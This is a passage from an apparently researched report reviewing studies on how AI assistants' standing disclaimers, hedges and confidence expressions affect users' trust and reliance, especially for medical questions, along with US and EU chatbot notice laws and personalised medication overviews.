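| Medical questions | 0.29 | Unlikely |
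| Therapeutic mental health support | 0.25 | Borderline |
| Healthy lifestyle guidance | 0.11 | Yes |
| Emotional companionship | 0.07 | Yes |

Companionship was the only task for which all five groups preferred the assistant. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value an assistant's immediate, uncritical company and see that benefit more easily than the risks. The comparison with search may matter too, since search results offer little companionship to someone who is lonely. People might have answered differently if asked to choose between an assistant and a phone call to a friend.

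### What a fall in trust can show

Zhou and colleagues conclude that risk information can correct misplaced trust. Their experiment found lower trust but did not measure whether people relied on the AI appropriately. Nobody had to accept or reject a wrong answer, and no professional had checked the five answers shown, so people may have lost trust that was justified.

The researchers also point out that the cards brought the trust levels of people who knew less about AI closer to those of people who knew more. That is a correction only if the better-informed people's trust was about right, which it may have been, but a two-question quiz doesn't establish that. Still, the trust scale included statements such as "I can always rely on them in a tough health situation", and anyone who stopped agreeing with that had probably learned something.

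The confidence results are just as hard to interpret. Someone who was wrongly sure of when to trust an assistant ought to become less sure, yet Zhou and colleagues treat lower confidence as a sign that risk information can backfire. The people who gained confidence may not have become any better at judging when to trust an assistant. The researchers measured confidence with a single question, and they acknowledge that being confident is not the same as making good decisions.

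The other participants also spent time reading about one fault after another, rating each card and writing down their thoughts, while the disclaimer group skipped that part of the experiment. By the end, those who read the cards could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. The fall of 0.4 points is therefore the effect of the whole exercise, and the content of the cards may account for only part of it. A company that put the same cards behind a help link, where few people would open them, should not expect the same result.

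Zhou and colleagues could have avoided this problem by giving the comparison group the same number of cards on a neutral topic, such as how to change an assistant's settings. Their comparison of health cards with general cards is more reliable because both groups had a similar task.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the people who use medicines most. Only 24 of the 500 participants were 65 or older, and 55% had at least a bachelor's degree. Everyone saw the cards once and answered the questions in the same session, so the experiment did not test whether the effect lasts.

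The experiment compares a short notice with a long lesson. Because every group received some warning, it can't show whether the short notice has any effect.

### Testing the short notice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, compared the notice with no notice. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each fitting two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the student read feedback, labelled as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other. Half the students saw a prominent line saying "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

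Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it. This is weak evidence that the warning failed, because these students were already unwilling to take the advice, so a warning could do little to reduce how often they followed it. The result is also too imprecise to show whether the warning helped. Given the confidence interval, the true rate with a warning could be anywhere from about 8% to 32%, so the warning might have halved the number of changes or doubled it. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, changing a diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake.

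Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, came closer to measuring appropriate reliance. They asked 400 US adults to answer two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and answered again. They could earn a small bonus for being right.

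One group saw the same reminder after every piece of advice, telling them to verify the information because the assistant "may not have complete information about your context". The researchers divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. For example, if people follow 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice, the ratio is 1.5. If a warning cuts those rates to 45% and 30%, people rely on the assistant less, but the ratio is still 1.5 because they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

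The reminder improved the ratio on the logic questions, where people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, but it made no clear difference on the jars. Perhaps people who took the reminder seriously could reread a logical argument and find the flaw, but had no way to count the jellybeans hidden in the middle of a jar. If so, a notice that tells people to check will help only those who can, which excludes many people with a medical question.

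One success on two logic questions is modest evidence, and the reminder did not significantly raise final scores. Bo and colleagues also warn that its effect may fade as people get used to it. Still, their study is the best evidence here that a fixed notice can do some good.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) is much weaker evidence, despite the claim in its subtitle that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence". Todkar asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice with no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. Placement had no statistically significant effect on how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them.

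Todkar nevertheless sees signs of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring anything that looks like a banner. The evidence is that, for passages about AI, the average influence rating was 3.11 out of 5 with a banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. But this means people gave a middling rating to the influence of a disclaimer that wasn't there, so the question can't have been measuring much. A few participants commented that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest and therefore more trustworthy. This is plausible and worth testing properly, but the study did not measure overconfidence.

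In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to false answers. They judge that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they examined. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail look more promising. In one experiment covering three kinds of task, such descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately. Zhou and colleagues' cards were also specific, but they covered language models in general and did not show users which answers in front of them were likely to be wrong.

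Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. Most experiments are designed to change whether people doubt or check an answer but measure only what they finally do, so they can't show at which step a notice failed.

### The same line under every answer

People see a standing disclaimer far more often than the three or four times in these experiments, so they have much more opportunity to habituate to it. The best experimental evidence on habituation comes from computer security warnings. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes research that measured people's brain activity as they repeatedly saw the same warnings. Activity in the area that processes images had fallen by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. The drop was larger for security warnings than for images of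 ordinary software.

People who have learned to dismiss one program's warnings, such as a browser's, may also dismiss similar-looking warnings in other programs. Attention recovers after a break, and it declines more slowly when the warning's appearance changes from one showing to the next.

These findings probably apply to AI notices, with some caveats. Less activity in the visual system shows that people are processing the image less, but they can remember what a notice says without looking at it again. Security warnings also tend to interrupt people and require a click, whereas a line of small grey type under a chat box may never get much attention in the first place.

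The larger problem with an AI notice is that it appears under every answer, right or wrong. Suppose one answer in 20 contains an error that matters. A user who checks every answer because of the notice will find no such error 19 times out of 20, and not checking will soon seem sensible. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue, and suggest that fixed disclaimers may work best for new users or for tools people use only occasionally.

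Varying the colour or wording of the notice might restore some attention to it, but the notice would still not show users which answer to check, whereas a well-placed hedge within an answer could.

None of the AI experiments has tested this over time. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study read the cards once, and those in Bo and colleagues' study saw four pieces of advice. Repetition can also help people learn, since viewers who saw a drug advertisement four times remembered more of its risks. A useful trial would spend several months showing a standing disclaimer to some regular users and not others, plant a few harmless errors and count how many each group caught.

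### Fewer answers with "I am not a doctor"

Assistants can also put a disclaimer in the answer itself, and for medical questions they used to do so fairly often. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) took 500 medical questions based on what people search for online and put each one three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

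| Year of release | Models | Answers with a disclaimer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo only | 26.3 |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4 |
| 2024 | Nine, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Opus | 7.5 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97 |

The decline is real, but the yearly averages make it look steadier than it is. The 2022 figure comes from a single model. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers and accounted for most of that year's average, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet added one to only 2.5%.

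Disclaimers were never common in AI answers about the risks that medicine labels cover. In 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays. Only four models were released that year, so the average should have been much higher than 1%.

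The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor, which is arguably more useful than "I am not a doctor" because it tells people what to do. They also accessed the models through the developer interface, so they did not count the standing disclaimers that ordinary users see on screen.

A later test was more reassuring. In July 2025, Reis and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin sent 227 questions from real patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the person should consult a medical professional. More urgent cases tended to get more urgent advice.

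The two findings are compatible. By 2025, models' answers seldom included a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor, but they nearly always advised people with undiagnosed symptoms to see one. The 97% figure applies only to such people, because the Berlin researchers excluded questions from anyone who already had a diagnosis or was in treatment. It doesn't show what happens when a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together. GPT-4o did most of the rating, and its ratings agreed only moderately well with those of the two doctors who checked a sample.

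The researchers judged a third of the questions minor enough for self-care or a delayed appointment, but three of the four models usually recommended seeing a professional for those too. DeepSeek-V3 varied its advice more. A user who gets the same advice about a mild rash and a worrying lump may start to ignore it, much as people ignore a disclaimer that always appears.

Neither study covers the assistants that people use in late 2026. Zhou and colleagues obtained five answers from a newer model, GPT-5.2, in January 2026. None contained a statement that the model was not a doctor, and only the answer about pre-diabetes suggested talking to one. Five answers are far too few to establish a trend, and the question about feeling lonely in a new city may not have called for a doctor.

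Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer that adapts to the seriousness of the case. The evidence for adapting the disclaimer is better than the evidence for including one in every answer, because people learn to ignore a sentence that appears every time.

### Notices that the law requires

Most laws that require AI companies to show users a notice are about telling users that they are talking to a machine, rather than that AI can make mistakes. By September 2026, 12 US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing, human-like conversations. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that the laws in California, New York and Hawaii were already in effect and that the other nine would follow in 2027. The laws commonly require companies to tell users that they are dealing with AI,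 but they differ in which products they cover and what they demand.

California's law, SB 243, requires a clear notice that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. New York requires a reminder every three hours for users of any age. These reminders are much less frequent than a notice under every answer.

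In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act also requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty was to apply from August 2026.

A person can know that ChatGPT is a machine and still believe a citation it invented. None of these duties is a general requirement to warn users of errors, so companies seem to include the line "AI can make mistakes" largely by choice. It may give them some legal protection, but probably not much. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot misinformed a customer. The tribunal held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A company that layers its risk information therefore can't assume that a fuller page will excuse a mistake in the chat.

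State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Some of the newest laws rely less on notices and more on changing the product. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). A New York law signed in October, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars companies from offering children chatbots that pretend to be human, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

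## Expressions of doubt inside an assistant's answer

A fixed notice is the same beside every answer, whether the law requires it or the company chose it. An expression of doubt inside an answer can vary with the question, but it helps users decide which answers to check only if wrong answers are more likely to contain one.

### Twenty wrong answers in a hundred

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong and hedges 20 of its answers. The user checks every hedged answer, finds any errors, and accepts the other 80 answers without checking. The table compares hedging at random with hedging mostly on the wrong answers.

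| | Hedges at random | Hedges mostly on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges on wrong answers | 4 | 15 |
| Hedges on right answers | 16 | 5 |
| Wrong answers the user accepts | 16 | 5 |
| Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | 20% | 75% |
| Chance that an unhedged answer is wrong | 20% | 6% |

The user does 20 checks either way, but catches 4 errors in the first case and 15 in the second. Random hedges are no better than choosing at random which answers to check. They leave a user who can't check and ignores hedged answers worse off, because that user gives up 16 right answers to avoid 4 wrong ones.

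Researchers separate two qualities that a hedge needs. Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the answers an assistant calls "80% certain" are right. Discrimination means that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An assistant that gets 80 out of 100 answers right would be perfectly calibrated if it wrote "I'm 80% sure" after every answer, but the user would not know which 20 to check.

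A common score for discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### When hedges fall at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large experiments on hedges in chatbot answers, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. One group had no AI, while the other three groups saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, four right and four wrong.

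One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. For another, half the answers opened with personal doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For the last, half opened with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right. The table shows their estimates of the percentage of questions people got right and of how willing people were to use the system.

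| | No hedges | Personal doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63.9 | 72.8 | 67.9 | 74.2 |
| Questions the AI got right | 88.5 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 33.0 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 64.7 |
| Willingness to use it (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Personal doubt raised accuracy by about nine points, which is surprising because the hedges were placed at random. They probably helped by making people check. In the personal-doubt group, people reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so checking a random answer had a 50% chance of finding an error. Random hedging becomes less worthwhile as assistants improve, because each check is less likely to find an error. The chance would be one in five with the assistant in the earlier example, and one in 20 with an assistant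 that is wrong 5% of the time.

The hedges worded as personal doubt also seem to have made people warier of answers without hedges. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the personal-doubt group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. This analysis was exploratory, and the impersonal wording had no such effect.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* reports no significant difference in accuracy between the two wordings, so it doesn't show that assistants should always say "I". The clear difference was that people were less willing to use the system that expressed personal doubt, which one participant called "very non-committal". A company that adopted the first-person wording might lose some users to a rival whose assistant sounded surer.

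Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 took them roughly as intended, thinking the system could not answer that particular question well, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or that its makers had restricted medical advice. Someone who thinks a hedge is there to avoid liability has little reason to check the answer.

People with no AI did best. They searched the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% among people who saw unhedged AI answers, which shows how readily people stop looking once they have an answer. An assistant that is right more than half the time would compare better with having no AI.

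### When hedges follow the errors

A language model assigns a probability to each word or answer it might produce, but users don't see these probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether the model's explanations conveyed them. In a series of experiments, 301 US adults read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was right.

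The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing. On the exam questions, these readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The explanations sounded much the same whether the model's probability was high or low.

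The researchers then had the models write versions that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain, as they should be. Longer explanations also made them more confident. Confidence was highest with long explanations, typically around 100 words, lower with short ones, and lowest when readers saw only the answer and the opening phrase. But readers of long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong.

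The researchers examined the effect of matched hedges by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to fit the model's probability. In those ratings, readers' confidence tracked the model's accuracy more closely, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, not a new trial, but it suggests that an assistant could convey much of its hidden uncertainty in a few words.

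However, it did not help people answer the exam questions themselves, because most didn't know enough to find a better answer when the model's was doubtful. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested well-placed and badly placed hedges more directly. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and an AI tries to pick it from 24 similar pieces. The person can't see which piece the AI picked. The researchers showed 210 UK adults some of these exchanges and asked whether they would accept each move. The AI had picked the right piece in only 36% of moves. The table gives the percentage of moves each group accepted.

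| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0 | 78.3 |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| The same, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 73.7 | 36.4 |
| The same, with hedges set by the model's own uncertainty | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8 | 30.1 |

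People who saw only the original message accepted right and wrong moves equally often, which shows they could not tell them apart. When hedges appeared only on wrong moves, people spotted errors almost as well as those who could see the board. Developers could not copy this method because the researchers looked up the right answers to decide where to put the hedges.

The fourth row shows the results of a method that a developer could use. The researchers asked the model how sure it was about each piece and added a hedge whenever its answer was uncertain enough. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong moves. Hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well, because 64% of all the moves were wrong.

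When one of these misplaced hedges was attached to a right move, people accepted the move 49% of the time, compared with 87% among people who saw the same description without a hedge. When the method failed to hedge a wrong move, people accepted it 62% of the time, compared with 56% among people who saw no hedges at all. The second difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if people take the absence of a hedge as a sign that the move is right.

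The precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without expressing any doubt, because people could compare the piece the AI described with the piece they wanted. An assistant that names the exact strength and form of a medicine gives a patient the same chance to notice that the box at home doesn't match.

The participants were judging somebody else's game and said only what they would do. People playing for themselves might pay more attention or get tired of checking.

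### Marking the doubtful words

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. In the same experiment that tested a reminder to verify, Bo and colleagues tried marking individual words. They coloured a word red if GPT-4o had given it a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. Another group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out themselves. These are the results for the law school logic questions.

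| Advice | Followed good advice (%) | Rejected bad advice (%) | Ratio of good to bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 | 44 | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71 | 56 | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words coloured | 52 | 62 | 1.35 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58 | 63 | 1.54 |

Coloured words made people reject more bad advice. People also seem to have rejected more good advice, though that increase could be due to chance. Neither the colours nor the implicit answer clearly improved the ratio. People who saw the colours also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it plain. Their own confidence rose more when they decided wrongly about whether to follow the advice than when they decided correctly.

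The probabilities may be part of the problem. A model can split its probability between "so" and "therefore" when the meaning is the same, and it can give a high probability to every word of a false sentence. A reader who sees a red word may reasonably think the fact is in doubt when only the choice of words was uncertain.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail for showing an AI's uncertainty. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with the help of fixed answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no information about uncertainty. Others saw one percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, or a heat map of the individual words.

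The heat map made people agree with the AI more often. Bo and colleagues saw the opposite on the logic questions, although both teams coloured words by their probability. Perhaps an answer with only a few dark red words looked as though someone had checked the rest. The single percentage and the diagram did not raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers.

The diagram also led people to do fewer web searches and check fewer of the links provided. They seem to have used the AI's stated uncertainty in place of outside evidence. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

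The researchers estimated and drew the uncertainty differently for each of the three groups, so the groups differed in more than the level of detail. They argue that each level needs its own method in practice, but the experiment can't show whether people's behaviour changed because of the detail itself or because, say, a diagram is more absorbing than a bar.

### How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy

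An assistant's expressions of doubt can be no more accurate than its estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. OpenAI's researchers have argued that standard training rewards guessing, which would make a model less likely to express doubt. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues more broadly that many well-known failures, from miscounting the letters in "strawberry" to writing stereotyped stories, are forms of poor calibration. It also argues that the usual tests miss much of the problem, particularly when a model works as an agent and must keep deciding whether to act, look for evidence or ask for help.

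When GPT-4.1 placed a piece in the puzzle game, the probabilities behind its choice averaged 97%, but it was right only 53% of the time across the full set of games. When Poelitz and colleagues asked it separately how likely each piece was to be the right one, its average confidence in the piece it had chosen fell to 55%, so asking directly removed nearly all of the overconfidence on average.

It did little to improve discrimination. The score was about 0.65 however the researchers measured confidence. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did little better, and across the three models the spread of stated beliefs predicted errors with scores between 0.55 and 0.66.

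A rule that hedged whenever this uncertainty was above the median would hedge 57% to 68% of the wrong moves and 41% to 48% of the right ones. In the earlier example, it would hedge about 12 of the 20 wrong answers and about 36 of the 80 right ones. About one in four hedged answers would then be wrong, only slightly more than the one in five among all answers.

As instructions became vaguer, the models made more mistakes and also became less certain. But when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% and the models' uncertainty barely changed. The models often chose a look-alike with almost as much confidence as they had given the right piece. If the same thing happens with drugs with similar names, an assistant will sound sure of the wrong one.

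They also seldom expressed the uncertainty they had. Given pictures of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-5 in 16.7%, and general hedges appeared in fewer than 1% of turns. GPT-5's questions were fairly well targeted, since it asked about twice as often when the AI in the original game had picked the wrong piece (22.3%) as when that AI had picked the right one (11.1%). A question also has an advantage over a hedge because the user can answer it immediately.

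One puzzle with pictures is a narrow basis for judging current assistants, and GPT-5.5 is no longer new. The older models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments did better, but on exam and trivia questions. This suggests that discrimination varies a lot with the task, not that it has got worse. A developer who finds that hedges work well for trivia should not assume that they will work for drug interactions.

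### What "likely" means

Even a well-placed hedge can fail if readers interpret its words differently than intended. People respond strongly to small changes in phrasing. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer (%) |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4 |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52 |
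| I'm fairly sure it's | 68 |
| I would answer it's | 68 |
| I'm quite sure it's | 92 |
| I am certain it's | 96 |

"Quite sure" and "pretty sure" differ by 40 percentage points, which few writers would expect. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so some of the gap may be noise. But the difference between "I'm not sure, maybe" and "I am certain" is far too large to be noise. An assistant that says "I'm not sure" about an answer with a 60% chance of being right may lead most readers to disregard it.

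Readers react less strongly to an expression of doubt when they also have other information to judge the answer by. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the answers came with an explanation and links, people still agreed with over 70% of the hedged answers.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared how people interpret expressions of uncertainty with how models use them. They took average human readings of 115 phrases from earlier research. They then prompted GPT-4o to use similar phrases while answering science questions, and calculated the value for each phrase that best predicted whether the model's answers were right.

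| Phrase | Average human reading (%) | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92 | 100 |
| Almost certain | 92 | 68 |
| Confident | 90 | 84 |
| Very likely | 85 | 36 |
| Likely | 66 | 0 |
| I think | 63 | 71 |

GPT-4o's answers were apparently less reliable when they included "very likely" than when they included "I think", although a reader would take "very likely" as a much stronger claim. The model usually sounds certain, so "very likely" may be a rare sign of doubt.

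The individual values are unreliable. The value of zero for "likely" probably reflects a few wrong answers rather than a general rule. Three phrases in the full table share the value 36% and three others share 84%, which suggests that there were too few examples to distinguish them. The values also measure how accurate GPT-4o's answers were when it used a phrase, not what the model would say the phrase means.

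Taken in their ordinary human meanings, GPT-4o's phrases predicted its accuracy quite well on the science questions. On a set of school maths problems, however, the discrimination score was 0.41, so answers that sounded more certain were slightly more likely to be wrong. The score rose to about 0.6 when Duan and colleagues fitted new values for the phrases to the model's own answers. A developer could in principle use a table of these values to replace the model's phrase with one that readers would understand correctly, but would need separate tables for different models and perhaps for different subjects.

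Patients estimate the risk of side effects much more accurately when a leaflet gives numbers than when it uses words like "common" or "rare". But the number in a leaflet usually comes from counting patients in a trial. When an assistant writes "I'm 60% confident", the model has produced the 60% in much the same way as the answer itself. A number would convey the assistant's estimate more exactly, whether or not the estimate is good.

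There is little evidence that numbers lead to better decisions about AI answers. The single percentage in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment did not reliably improve accuracy. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people sensibly followed advice with high confidence scores more often than advice with low ones. Their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. Kim and colleagues used words rather than numbers in their experiment, partly because people find words more intuitive and because even experts often misread numerical uncertainty.

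A fair test would use the same answers and estimates and vary only how the doubt is expressed. Some readers would see "I think", others "60% confident", and others "I get about 6 in 10 questions like this right". The last would be closest to a medicine leaflet, provided the developer had counted how often the assistant got such questions right.

### Fewer caveats or more

People who want fewer caveats argue that caveats make the answer harder to find. A few extra sentences about cancer risk made readers of the Rheutopia handout worse at picking out the side effects, and a paragraph of general warnings could well make it harder to pick out the main points of a chatbot's answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people were less confident in an answer that came with only "I am not sure" than in answers with an explanation attached. An assistant that follows its doubt with 100 words of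 reasoning may lead readers to take the doubt less seriously.

A caveat also loses its meaning if it appears on every answer. There is stronger evidence that unnecessary hedges make people doubt correct answers than that people stop noticing hedges they see often. In the puzzle experiment, hedging a correct move made people much less willing to accept it. It is not known whether people stop noticing hedges after months of use, since even Kim and colleagues' participants saw only eight answers.

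Too much doubt might also drive people away from answers that would have helped them. Zhou and colleagues found that their risk cards lowered trust without making people more confident about when to use an assistant. They cite earlier work suggesting that lower trust can lead people to avoid a system altogether.

The argument for more caveats is that people readily believe fluent text. Participants in the puzzle experiment accepted 78% of wrong moves when these came without hedges or descriptions. People who saw wrong, unhedged answers from Copilot did about half as well as people who had no AI. A friendly tone may make this worse. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people agreed more often with a warm chatbot specifically when it was wrong. Although 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, some who trusted the chatbot either didn't check its claims or asked the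 same chatbot to check them.

Links to sources are a possible but unreliable alternative to caveats. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim. It adds that the evidence on hedges comes from controlled experiments, whereas real conversations mix hedges with many other cues. Records of those conversations show what users type next, but mostly not what they believe or do afterwards.

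The evidence for more caveats comes mainly from experiments in which the AI was wrong at least half the time, so extra doubt was bound to look helpful. An assistant that is right 95% of the time has far more correct answers that hedging could lead people to doubt, so it must be much better at identifying its likely errors before frequent hedging does more good than harm. Frequent hedging might still be worthwhile when an error could be dangerous and checking is easy, as with a dose printed on the box.

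Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guidance page for people who design AI products, suggests phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" and "I am 60% confident that…" as a way to match an assistant's language to its performance. The page cites the work of Kim and colleagues. The aim is sensible, but they placed the hedges in their experiment at random, so their results can't show what matching would achieve.

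Microsoft also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their actual users. Kim and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, give regulators similar advice and oppose blanket requirements to express uncertainty until there is more research. Developers could easily satisfy a rule that counted hedges by adding "I'm not sure" to every answer. They could instead report how often their hedged and unhedged answers are wrong, which would show whether the hedges help users decide what to check.

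## Fitting warnings to the individual reader

A hedge can be tailored to the question, but people who ask the same question may need different answers. A warning about kidney disease matters a great deal to one patient who wants a painkiller and not at all to another. To tailor a warning to the reader, a writer has to know or guess something about them. Most efforts to tailor medicine information use pharmacy records or ask the patient, while AI assistants mostly guess.

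### An overview of all a patient's medicines

A pharmacy knows which medicines it has given a patient, so it can tailor information without asking questions. In the Netherlands, the drug company Teva offers a personalised paper overview that patients receive with the ordinary pharmacy labels. For each medicine, the overview gives the label text, the time of day to take it, what it treats, and advice and warnings, with photographs and icons.

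Schackmann, van Dijk and colleagues (2022) tested the overview in *Comprehensibility of a personalized medication overview compared to usual-care prescription drug labels*. They sent online questionnaires to 900 members of a Dutch consumer panel, and 604 completed them. The questionnaires asked people to imagine collecting three, five or eight medicines. About half saw only the ordinary labels, and the rest also saw the overview. Everyone could look back at the material while answering.

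The questions covered omeprazole, a stomach medicine with simple instructions, and levodopa/carbidopa, a Parkinson's medicine with more complicated ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except in the two rows about the medicine's purpose, which show the percentage of people who said that purpose was clear.

| Question | Labels only | Labels and overview |
|---|---|---|
| Omeprazole: how often to take it | 96 | 96 |
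| Omeprazole: what time of day | 80 | 80 |
| Omeprazole: what to watch out for | 93 | 93 |
| Omeprazole: purpose is clear | 10 | 85 |
| Levodopa/carbidopa: how often to take it | 85 | 76 |
| Levodopa/carbidopa: what time of day | 92 | 86 |
| Levodopa/carbidopa: what to watch out for | 91 | 89 |
| Levodopa/carbidopa: purpose is clear | 3 | 83 |

The overview led to a large improvement only in people's knowledge of what each medicine was for, which the ordinary labels did not mention. The paper's abstract calls this a gain in "usage advice", which sounds broader than it was. Like the drug facts box, the overview helped by supplying missing facts.

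The overview did not help people understand the warnings. With the more complicated medicine, people who also had the overview did slightly worse on how often and when to take it. Schackmann and colleagues suggest that the shorter label made the main instruction easier to find and was familiar to older patients. They also point out that a pharmacy would normally explain the overview, but their participants received no instructions.

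The number of medicines made no difference, although the researchers had expected the overview to help most when people had eight. This may be because the researchers' questions each covered only one medicine. Someone taking eight medicines has to work out which to take at breakfast and which at bedtime, and a single overview might well help with that.

Only 25 participants had inadequate health literacy by the study's measure, even though the researchers had tried to recruit such people. The experiment therefore can't show whether a personalised overview would narrow the literacy gap that remained with redesigned Medication Guides.

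### Choosing a statin from the label

The Dutch overview lists a patient's medicines but does not judge whether any of them is suitable. People who buy a nonprescription drug have to judge whether it suits them, which regulators call self-selection. Applying the label in this way is demanding, because buyers have to compare the conditions listed on the package with their own age, illnesses and other medicines.

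Statins, which lower cholesterol and help prevent heart attacks, show how hard this can be. They are generally safe, but fewer than half of the Americans who should take one do. Several companies have tried to sell them without a prescription in the United States, but the FDA has not approved any.

In an early Merck study in which people used lovastatin as they would at home, many relied on a doctor's advice to decide whether the drug suited them. Nearly 38% of the women who took it were under 55, and some were young enough to become pregnant, although the proposed label warned against use in pregnancy. Merck then rewrote the label, added a decision tree and tested the result on more than 1,400 people in a simulated shop with a pharmacist available.

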